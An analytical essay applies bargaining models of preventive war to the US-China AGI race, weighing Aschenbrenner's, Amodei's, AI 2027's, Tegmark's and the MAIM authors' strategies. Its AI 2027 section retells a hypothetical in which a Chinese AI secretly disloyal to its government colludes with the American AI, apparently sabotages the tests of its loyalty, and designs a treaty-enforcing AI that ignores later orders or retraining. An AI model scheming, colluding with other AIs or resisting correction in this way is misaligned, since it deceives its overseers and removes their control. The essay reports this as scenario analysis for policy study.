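Powell's own test is harder to meet. He assumes that L could credibly promise to keep only what it could win by fighting, p − c_L, and let F have the rest. Bargaining with counteroffers gives L the same amount. The table applies this test to the sudden fall from 0.4 to 0.1, where attacking at once is worth 3 to F, and assumes that F receives all of today's stake if it waits.

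| Bargaining after the shift | L's share | F's share | F's total if it waits | F's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War costs L 0.20, F can make counteroffers | 0.70 | 0.30 | 3.70 | Wait |
| War costs L 0.10, F can make counteroffers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.80 | Attack |
| War costs L 0.05, F can make counteroffers | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.35 | Attack |
| L makes the final offer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Attack |

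The better L's terms will be after the shift, the less F gains by waiting for it. The ability to win with few losses and the power to make the final offer both increase L's leverage after the shift, and both give F a reason to attack before it. The nearly bloodless victory that Aschenbrenner expects would put the leader near the bottom of the table. A leader that expected heavier losses in a war would get a worse settlement but face less risk of attack before the shift.

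If the shift is very fast, today's concession matters little, and under Powell's test F attacks if its chance of winning will drop by more than c_F + c_L, the sum of the two sides' costs of war. That sum is also the width of the bargaining range.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's leader, which has to prove its strength to get a deal. If China learns about the lead while it can still attack, the proof may provoke a war. Powell uses the run-up to the Second World War to show that better information can make war more likely. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure of what Hitler wanted. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, he did not "see any way of accommodating him". The British had learned about Hitler's aims rather than his future strength,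 but this too made them surer that they would rather fight than keep making concessions.

For Aschenbrenner's scenario to end in a settlement rather than an attack, the trailing state would have to remain doubtful about the US lead until it was too weak to attack, and then become certain of it almost at once. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leader with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its army. He adds that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by promoting how much AGI could do.

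The leader may be tempted to attack too. Mueller points out that a state that had just developed AGI might strike its rivals to preserve its advantage. Powell describes another motive, which doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and if both sides expect to pay indefinitely, one may prefer a war that ends the expense. In his model this happens whenever fighting would destroy less than the two states spend on deterring each other. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might oblige the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". An AI race that takes a larger share of both countries' electricity and capital each year could lead Washington or Beijing to consider whether war would be better than continuing the race.

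### What a promise of non-interference is worth

Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to rely on a promise of non-interference after losing the power to punish a breach. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both the rising and the declining state would like such a guarantee to work, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Lawyers get around a similar problem with binding arbitration, but Powell notes that this works only if the loser can't ignore the ruling. No court could enforce a ruling against a state as powerful as the one Aschenbrenner describes.

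The promise is worth only what the leader will later want to give. Suppose L leaves F with half of the stake today and promises it half forever, but F expects nothing if L breaks its word. Attacking is worth 3 to F, as before. F will wait only if it thinks L is more than 56% likely to keep the promise.

A dominant United States might keep a promise not to interfere with China. If superintelligence made the country enormously rich, leaving China alone could require little sacrifice, and Aschenbrenner defends a world in which people with very different values can flourish. But the same chapter of Situational Awareness describes the Chinese Communist Party as a regime built on the worship of a mass murderer and lists its crimes against Uyghurs and Hong Kong. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably wonder how long the non-interference would last, particularly since the promise would have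 to bind presidents who had not made it.

The official might also care more about the party than about the country. Powell finds that when two factions compete for office, the ruling faction may choose war over a settlement that is better for the state as a whole if winning would improve its chances of staying in power. A deal that made most Chinese people richer but left the party exposed to American-backed opponents could fail for this reason.

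### Slowing the shift

Since speed causes much of the trouble, the most direct remedy is for the leader to advance more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a version of this in *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown and ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence would arrive in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, another writer of *AI 2027*, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

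Progress under the slowdown would still be fast by ordinary standards. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by about 2035 only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs under the plan, and economic output would grow about twofold each year. That need not provoke an attack, because F cares about its strength relative to L's. If both countries' capabilities double together, f doesn't change. But the same growth could produce a dangerous shift if one country converted it into weapons faster than the other.

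The leader can also slow down before there is an agreement. In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing the United States also slows China, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. One measure he lists is a limit on how companies divide their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. The follower doesn't have to trust a promise about the distant future, because it can see the leader slowing down now and can still attack later if the leader speeds up again. The obvious objection is that the leader gives up part of the lead it hoped to bargain with.

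Sarah Kreps doubts that slower is safer. In her chapter of the collection, she argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps is concerned with misjudgement, whereas in Powell's model F attacks after judging the situation correctly. An open race would reduce misjudgement but could make the attack in Powell's model more likely, unless openness also slowed the leader down. The model therefore supports a slow and open rise, which would be hard to achieve through a secret government project.

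### Giving up something now

A leader that can't credibly promise future concessions can offer something today instead. In the simple model, even all of today's stake wouldn't be enough to prevent an attack, because it is worth only 1 and F can get 3 by attacking. L would have to transfer an asset that it can't take back and that stays valuable to F after L becomes dominant. If F also received all of today's stake, the asset would need to be worth at least 0.22 to F in every later period.

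A dominant state could seize territory or money in foreign banks, so knowledge is a better candidate. A country that had learned how to make a cure or a cheap source of energy would still know how after relations soured. The "peaceful benefits" in Aschenbrenner's deal might include such knowledge, but it would help China only if China were left in peace to use it.

Chips or advanced models would protect the follower more directly by making it stronger. Under the simple condition, F stays peaceful if the transfer keeps its later chance of winning at 0.32 or more. L's chance is then at most 0.68, but it needs 0.7 to make a credible threat if its losses from war would be 0.2. In this example, L loses its leverage if it transfers enough power to prevent the attack.

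The size of each transfer matters too. Powell reports Fearon's result that two states bargaining over sources of strength need never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only a little, even though one state keeps losing ground. They risk fighting when a single concession changes the balance abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. An agreement to transfer computing power in small instalments would therefore be safer than one that depended on handing over a single decisive model.

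Mueller, by contrast, thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, so that the receiving state has something to lose. A leader that hands everything over at the start can't use the rewards to influence the follower later, but if it keeps control of them, the follower has to trust it.

### Verification and the power to punish

Verification can show whether a state is keeping an agreement, but it can't enforce it. It is useful for a joint slowdown because, if inspectors find that L has started a forbidden training run, F learns of it before the balance has shifted and can still respond. It is much less useful for an already dominant state's promise of non-interference, since China would hardly need inspectors to detect US interference in its affairs.

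AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspections of whole AI laboratories, detailed enough to enforce fine-grained limits on research. It argues that China would have a strong incentive to accept if the United States slowed down at home first and offered mutual audits. Such inspections would face the conflict between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who can follow a laboratory's research can also learn how to copy it.

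AI 2027 discusses less intrusive methods. Spies and satellites could look for large training runs, though a well-hidden one might escape them. Switching off all advanced chips would be the easiest rule to check and the most expensive to follow. The two countries could also seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports the chip's activity, provided both help design the devices and inspect them regularly. None of these methods would find every secret data centre, but AI 2027 argues that this may not matter at first, because a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast.

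A device that let the follower remotely disable the leader's chips would go further, because the follower could punish a violation without a war. The guarantee would fail once the leader could build enough chips without the device. Mueller considers a cruder version, in which the United States deliberately leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure its rivals. The infrastructure would have to be exposed enough for a rival to do serious damage. That is difficult to arrange when private companies own many interchangeable data centres, and the companies would also have to agree to be targets.

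*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends the opposite approach, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient. In the model, this lowers f, the chance that an attack today succeeds. If F expects to be left with nothing, it attacks only when f is above 0.2, so protection that brings f below that level prevents an attack without any promise from L. L would have to improve its defences gradually, though, because a sudden improvement would itself shift power in a way that F might want to prevent.

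### The treaty in AI 2027

The most ambitious remedy is to build a machine that enforces the treaty against both governments. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes one in detail. In the "slowdown" ending, one of the scenario's two, the leading American company, OpenBrain, gives up its lead to make its AI safer. By December 2027, its AI is about as capable as that of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. But Washington has pushed most of the other American companies' computing power into OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. AIs do all the research on both sides, so computing power determines who pulls ahead.

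China is then level with the United States but about to fall behind quickly, which is the most dangerous moment in Powell's model. The Chinese leaders want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. The talks fail because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither fully trusts the technology for checking on the other. By February 2028 the American AI speeds up research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold. The American president decides to race for outright victory, hoping that China won't fight or, if it does, that the two countries can reach a deal before the war turns nuclear.

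The two AIs make the deal in July 2028. DeepCent's system, which secretly cares nothing for China, approaches the American system without its government's knowledge. They divide the resources of space roughly according to power, and the American side gets most of them. Since neither trusts the other, they agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. Factories switch to making chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs, and both countries replace their old chips in stages, finishing at about the same time. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

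This answers the commitment problem quite well. L can't exploit its later strength, because the same systems that make it strong enforce the treaty. Replacing the chips gradually also avoids the sudden jump in power that could tempt one side to break the agreement halfway through.

The treaty that Beijing signs is a decoy, and Consensus-1 secretly enforces a private bargain between the two countries' AIs. American diplomats had warned the Chinese in June 2028 that their AI was probably disloyal, but the Chinese suspected a trick and relied on tests that the AI may have sabotaged. In 2030 the Chinese Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes it from power. Countries then join a world government that the United States obviously controls. A treaty-enforcing AI can bind the leading country only if the trailing country can check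 for itself what the AI will enforce, which would be especially hard if the trailing country's own AI is less capable or less trustworthy.

The story also doesn't show a leader offering terms after it has clearly won, because China still has a superhuman AI and a growing robot army when the deal is made. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the ending a forecast, not a recommendation. Their 2026 plan includes a much earlier slowdown, which would avoid having to trust two rival superintelligences to write the treaty.

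### Whether the follower would attack

Beijing might not see the shift coming, or might not believe in it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and says that US security is too weak to prevent this. But it adds that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could miss its chance to attack. In the example with the promise, F waits as long as it puts the chance of losing everything below 44%, so a follower can take the danger quite seriously and still not attack.

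Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that the shift would be large. In their chapter of the collection, they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and to be so unsure how long any lead will last that they have little reason to do anything dramatic. China's progress by 2025, despite American export controls, supported their view. That progress would be less reassuring if automated research turned a small difference in computing power into a large difference in capability, as it does in AI 2027.

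The risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, offers a framework for thinking about these beliefs. According to the newsletter Import AI, their argument implies that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack. Washington could hardly avoid this problem by keeping quiet, because its bargaining strategy depends on persuading Beijing that the US lead is decisive.

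The strongest reason to expect restraint is the damage that war with a nuclear power would do. Suppose F expects to be left with nothing next period. If it would lose 0.3 per period from war, instead of 0.1, attacking is worth 1, no more than it can get by waiting. American nuclear retaliation would destroy far more than that in almost any dispute. For this reason, Mueller expects large wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter. But he mentions Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a case of desperate leaders starting a disastrous war. Chinese leaders who expected to lose everything might make a similar choice.

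China's incentive to attack also depends on whether its nuclear weapons would survive a US lead in AI. Fearon argues that they would, in which case China's position on its most vital interests would not collapse and it would have much less reason to attack. Aschenbrenner argues that the lead would overcome them, which would make a settlement on American terms possible but also give China its strongest reason to strike first.

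Nuclear threats are less convincing against small attacks. Few people would believe that Washington would risk a nuclear war over a damaged power station or a corrupted training run, especially if it couldn't prove who was responsible. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may do too little damage to be useful, and that crippling an industry as large as American AI would take more than a few of them. But a follower could stop the shift in power without winning a war. If sabotage could delay the leader long enough, with far less expense and risk, it would be worth trying in many cases where a full-scale attack would not.

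## The entente strategy, October 2024: military superiority and shared benefits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei combines the threat of superior force with an offer to share what AI produces. A country that is behind in AI has less reason to attack the leader if it expects to benefit from the leader's success. Most of the essay is about curing diseases and reducing poverty, and the strategy takes up about two paragraphs. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to be ahead when "powerful AI" (the term he prefers to AGI) arrives.

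Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies gains "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, offered to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. The worst adversaries become isolated and are eventually better off taking the same bargain, in which they give up competing, receive all the benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe". Amodei hopes the democracies can then turn their superiority into "a durable advantage". He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He presents the plan as his current guess and expects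 it to be very difficult.

In a footnote, Amodei says "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American research institute. RAND doesn't seem to have published a paper under that title. The closest match may be *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, which urges the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND at the time, co-wrote it, but nothing ties it to the footnote. Another co-author, Eric Schmidt, helped write Mutual Assured AI Malfunction three months later. RAND's more recent work includes Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy, which they say is not meant for winning the race.

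Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones. He predicts that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expects a "bipolar" world if China can get the chips and a "unipolar" one, at least for a while, if export controls prevent that. He adds that the temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help make even smarter ones. His earlier essay gives a reason to doubt this, since he predicts in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine" because other things eventually limit progress more than intelligence does.

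He also argues that China could be more powerful than the United States if their AI were equally good, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. In the bargaining model, the American chance of winning a war, p, might then be only 0.4 without an AI lead, instead of 0.5. A lead would have to raise p by 0.3 instead of 0.2 to reach the threshold of 0.7, because part of it would only offset China's other strengths.

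### What a reward adds to a threat

So far, the leader, L, could obtain concessions only by threatening the follower, F, and the threat was credible only when p was above 0.7. Offering a reward instead can work at any value of p. Suppose L wants to raise its share of the stake from 0.5 to 0.7. F loses 0.2 and will agree if it receives benefits worth more than that. L gains if it gives up less than 0.2 to supply them. Medicines and software could meet both conditions quite easily, since they are cheap to copy and can be worth a great deal to the recipient.

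L can also combine the threat with a reward. At p = 0.8, F would have to concede a share of 0.6 anyway to prevent a war, so a benefit worth slightly more than 0.1 would get L to 0.7. At p = 0.65 the threat adds nothing, and the reward has to cover the whole 0.2. The entente could therefore gain from a lead too small for coercion, which is an advantage over Aschenbrenner's approach of waiting until victory is certain. Rewards may also make the follower less dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors give technology-sharing agreements as an example of a way to make the status quo more attractive than a preventive attack.

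For a reward to work, F has to believe that L will deliver the benefits if F agrees and withhold them if F refuses. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek weakens the second belief. He writes in a footnote that the goal is not to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, and that "everyone should be able to benefit". If China will get these benefits anyway, the coalition can't trade them for anything. Amodei may mean that the benefits would follow a settlement. But a democratic government would find it hard to withhold a cancer drug for years over a dispute about military AI, and the company that made the drug would want to sell it.

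### How much early access is worth

The coalition can demand concessions only in return for what China can't get elsewhere. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. If China can build everything itself ten months later, the coalition can offer only ten months' earlier access.

That is worth less than it may sound. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used above, delaying all the benefits by ten months reduces their value by about 8%. A delay of one year reduces it by 10%, two years by 19% and five years by 41%. These figures hold even if AI keeps improving, provided China gets each advance with the same delay. A coalition with a one-year lead may promise China all the benefits of AI, but this raises their value to China by only about a tenth, and in exchange the coalition asks China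 to stop competing altogether.

Amodei expected export controls to widen the gap, which would make the offer more valuable. He thought China could smuggle in tens of thousands of chips, but probably not millions. If China could never catch up, the coalition would be offering the full value. But in 2026, Anthropic described Chinese models as still close to American ones. It attributed this to talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The coalition can try to close the loopholes and stop the distillation, but it can't do much about the talent.

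Some benefits would probably reach China without anyone's permission. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa because people bought them, and he thinks many AI-accelerated technologies may spread the same way. The coalition's growth also makes exclusion harder, because in each new member country a company could resell software to China or a scientist could pass on the recipe for a drug. To isolate its adversaries, the coalition has to share its technology with most of the world, which leaves it with fewer secrets to bargain with.

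Access to the AI itself may be easier to control than access to its products. China could copy a drug once it knew the formula, but not a data centre containing a million chips. Computing power is therefore one of the best things the coalition could offer, but also one of the most useful to a military rival.

### Rewards that make the follower stronger

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies bargaining between states over something, such as territory, that also helps them win wars. In each period, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. The shares they agree on determine each side's chance of winning in the next period, so a state that gives something up then bargains from a weaker position.

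As long as small transfers of a resource only slightly change the odds of winning a war, the stronger state takes it gradually, in amounts small enough that the weaker one would rather concede than fight. This is known as "salami tactics". Where it stops depends on how much the resource affects those odds.

Suppose L proposes the divisions, each state starts with half of the computing power and an even chance of winning a war, and a war would lower F's payoff by 0.1 in every period.

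- If an extra 10 percentage points of computing power raise L's chance of winning by 5 points, L can gradually increase its share to 70%. Its chance of winning is then 60%, and F would rather fight than accept less than the remaining 30%.
- If the same 10 points raise L's chance by 20 points, L can gradually take everything. If L had started with less than 40%, however, it would have gone on losing until it had only 10%.

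In the first example, a leader that has given away too much can recover, because the shares drift back towards 70%. In the second, a leader whose share falls below 40% can't stop the decline. The second is closer to the world Amodei has in mind, where a limited advantage in AI brings military superiority. If a small lead is decisive, the coalition has a powerful threat, but sharing anything that reduces the lead is also riskier.

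The coalition could share finished products while keeping the means of making them. Sharing a malaria vaccine wouldn't change p, but Amodei also expects AI to bring poor countries better energy technology, transport drones and logistics, all of which an army could use. In what he calls a "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times as large after a decade. A rival that grew that fast could afford much larger armed forces, which could matter in a war over marginal territory even if nuclear weapons still ruled out conquest.

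The leader could also rent out the technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests making access to new chips, chip design tools and large cloud services conditional on safety standards that auditors can check. If the recipient broke the rules, the supplier could end exports or switch chips off remotely. This would protect the leader, but if China ran its hospitals and factories on such chips, the United States would have a new way to hurt it. Threatening a cut-off would be much more credible than threatening war, because a cut-off would harm the United States far less. Chinese leaders would probably regard that dependence as part of what they were giving up for access.

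### What China's rulers would be agreeing to

Amodei hopes that AI will eventually weaken autocracies from within. He mentions Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to rally people against a dictator. Amodei imagines a superhumanly effective AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket that dictators could not block or censor. A government that accepted the coalition's technology might therefore be giving its people the means to overthrow it.

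Anders Corr, a political scientist who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, sees this as a strength of the plan. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) proposes offering China AI-enhanced goods and services on condition that it stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr believes Amodei was the first to publish this combination. He wants the G7 and NATO to form a joint task force and carry out the strategy within months.

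Corr admits that the scenario may sound unlikely. It requires democracies to have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and AI to become so capable that its benefits are almost unimaginable. In that case, he thinks, Beijing might voluntarily lift its censorship to get them. But Chinese officials can read Corr's article too, and if they believe that the goods in the first stage will lead to the democratic movement in the second, they have a strong reason to refuse the goods.

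The rulers who would decide whether to accept the deal might lose power as a result. Suppose that ruling is worth 1 a year to them, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Accepting the deal would make the country richer and raise the value of ruling to 1.5 a year, but it would also create a new risk of being overthrown. They would do better to refuse if that risk were above about 5.6% a year. If the deal doubled the value of ruling, the threshold would still be only about 11% a year. Gains to ordinary people affect the rulers' decision only if they also make the rulers richer or safer.

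Libya is a discouraging precedent. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed him, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule.

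China's recent history might reassure its leaders. As Amodei recalls, American policymakers believed twenty years ago that free trade would liberalize China as it grew richer. Instead, the party gained from the trade and kept control. If the party expected the same outcome again, it might well accept the coalition's offer, but the democracies would then have less reason to expect the reforms that Corr hopes to win.

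Amodei's best answer is that refusal could also endanger the party, because Chinese citizens might turn against a government that denied them cures available almost everywhere else. That would be most likely if China couldn't develop the cures itself, so the danger also depends on how long the coalition can keep its technology scarce. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would require less of the party, if Beijing could trust it.

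### After the lead has gone

A temporary lead can bring a gain that partly lasts. Suppose L's chance of winning a war, p, stays at 0.8 long enough for L to raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7, using both threats and rewards. F then catches up, and p falls back to 0.5. F's threat to fight is now credible because p + c_F is 0.6, less than the 0.7 that L holds. L has to give back 0.1 to avoid a war, but it keeps the other 0.1 because F wouldn't gain by fighting for it.

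If F would lose 0.3 from a war instead of 0.1, L could keep everything it had gained. Taking back a concession could therefore be as hard for a nuclear rival as extracting one had been for L.

This applies to things that F could recover only by fighting, such as territory. A promise to stop competing in AI is harder to preserve than a border, because China could break it simply by building data centres. The United States would then have to start the confrontation, and once the two sides were level again, its threat would no longer be credible.

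Borders aren't always safe either. In 1994, a Russia weakened by the Soviet collapse promised to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014. Russia was still weaker than the United States, but it only needed to be stronger than Ukraine and to believe that Washington wouldn't fight over Crimea.

An agreement with China might last longer if China had dismantled much of its chip industry, which would take years to rebuild, or if a later Chinese government no longer wanted to compete. The lead might also last, as Amodei hopes. The coalition could then enforce the agreement indefinitely, but China could not make the coalition keep supplying the benefits. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would also have the motive Powell describes for a preventive attack.

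### Nuclear precedents

Amodei compares his offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s. Aschenbrenner uses both Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for sharing superintelligence with a wide group of countries. The earlier Baruch Plan is closer to what both men want from China, because the United States proposed it while it was the only country with atomic bombs.

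Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. It abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan that December. Meanwhile it continued its own programme, with help from spies inside the American one, and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

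The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. In 1946 the United States had few bombs, the Soviet army was very strong in Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. Stalin could also expect to have his own bomb within a few years, so he had little reason to make large concessions for a share in the technology. Many historians doubt that either government was ready to accept real international control. So although the episode shows that a monopoly can last four years without producing a settlement, it doesn't prove that a larger lead would have failed.

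Political scientists still disagree about how much leverage nuclear superiority brings. Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied about 200 coercive threats and found that nuclear states were no better than other states at extracting concessions. The successes Kroenig counted include states that only defended what they already had, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings are more relevant to an attempt to make China give something up.

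President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, after the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. The United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and guard against military ones. The programme also spread knowledge and materials useful for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although most recipients never built a bomb.

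The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more encouraging. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 countries belong, and only nine have nuclear weapons. The exchange has lasted more than half a century, even though the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

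But the United States got this treaty by negotiating with its main rival, the Soviet Union, not by defeating or outpacing it. The Soviet Union was approaching nuclear parity, and both countries kept their weapons. As Fearon writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, both had come to see a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Many countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons relied on American protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to weapons. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty only in 1992, as a recognized nuclear power.

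So the treaty is a good precedent for the wide group of countries in Amodei's plan, but a poor one for the final step, in which the strongest adversary gives up. It better supports an agreement in which the United States and China both keep advanced AI and work together to prevent everyone else from using it in the most dangerous ways. Fearon thinks the two countries may have a common interest in containing AI-designed chemical and biological weapons. He expects this to be much harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because scientists would benefit greatly from wide access to the same tools and inspectors would struggle to find forbidden work.

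### An AI that nobody controls

The entente strategy assumes that the coalition can control the AI it builds. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that it probably could not. He thinks that a Western race for AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, that both sides will cut corners on safety, and that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because both sides lose if either one wins the race. If he is right, the United States could be years ahead and still have no leverage, because it could not control the system that gave it the lead.

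Tegmark would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, and would prohibit AGI until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees. The United States and China would each adopt such rules for their own benefit, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. They could later coordinate their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

In the comments on the essay, Akash asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate. Tegmark replied that restraint doesn't depend on an agreement, because neither government has an interest in letting one of its own companies build something that would remove it from power. He said leaders in both countries fail to see this because of wishful thinking and disinformation.

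His reply works if each government's own restraint makes it safer. Suppose the whole stake is worth 1, a controlled lead would raise L's share from 0.5 to 0.9, and losing control would be worth −5 to L. If China holds back, racing is worthwhile for L only when the chance of losing control is below about 7%. According to Corr, Amodei estimated in 2023 that AI had a 10 to 25% chance of destroying humanity. On these numbers, Amodei should also prefer that both sides hold back. But if China races and runs the same risk, stopping would not make L safer and would let China take the lead. Each government then does best by copying the other, so both need a way to find out what the other is doing. A mathematical model from RAND similarly represents the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits and risks of being first.

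Other commenters questioned whether AGI is as uncontrollable as Tegmark believes, and pointed to published plans for controlling it. One thought Tegmark and Amodei might disagree mainly about whether permanent dictatorship is a greater danger than loss of control. Several criticized Tegmark's alternative, tool AI. One argued that because Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, his advice amounts to building AI safely, without enough detail about how. Another pointed out that a harmless assistant could help someone build a dangerous system. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

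One commenter liked the plan but doubted that governments could enforce it for long. Even if every large training run stopped, better algorithms and hardware would keep reducing the cost of building AGI. The commenter expected that within about ten years it could be built in small private data centres, then on home servers and finally on ordinary computers. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines to prevent cheating. The entente would face the same problem, because export controls on millions of chips would no longer give it a lead if China needed only a few thousand.

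## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, March 2025: leverage held by the side that is behind

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect a large American lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a state far enough ahead in AI could dominate its rivals, but they don't expect the rivals to let it get that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a government that tries to build superintelligence first invites sabotage, and that this threat should deter it from trying. The threat gives the state that is behind leverage over the leader until the lead becomes overwhelming.

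Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data, at the time. The three call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

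### The threat

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare sole possession of superintelligence to the advantage of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. A leader that keeps control of such a system can use it against rivals, but if the leader loses control, the system may threaten everyone. Rival governments therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they think the leader's intentions are friendly.

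In "Superintelligence Strategy", the most worrying activity is an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for the fully automated AI research behind Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. A rival that discovered such a project could start with spying and covert disruption. If the project continued, the rival could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

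Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments already have the motive and the means to sabotage rival AI projects, but that a crisis could easily get out of hand. They want governments to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both sides would accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report violations without revealing other secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until governments can check on each other well enough to replace it.

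Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the kind of secret Manhattan Project Aschenbrenner expects, because China would notice anything that large and would probably act before it was finished.

### What sabotage is worth to each side

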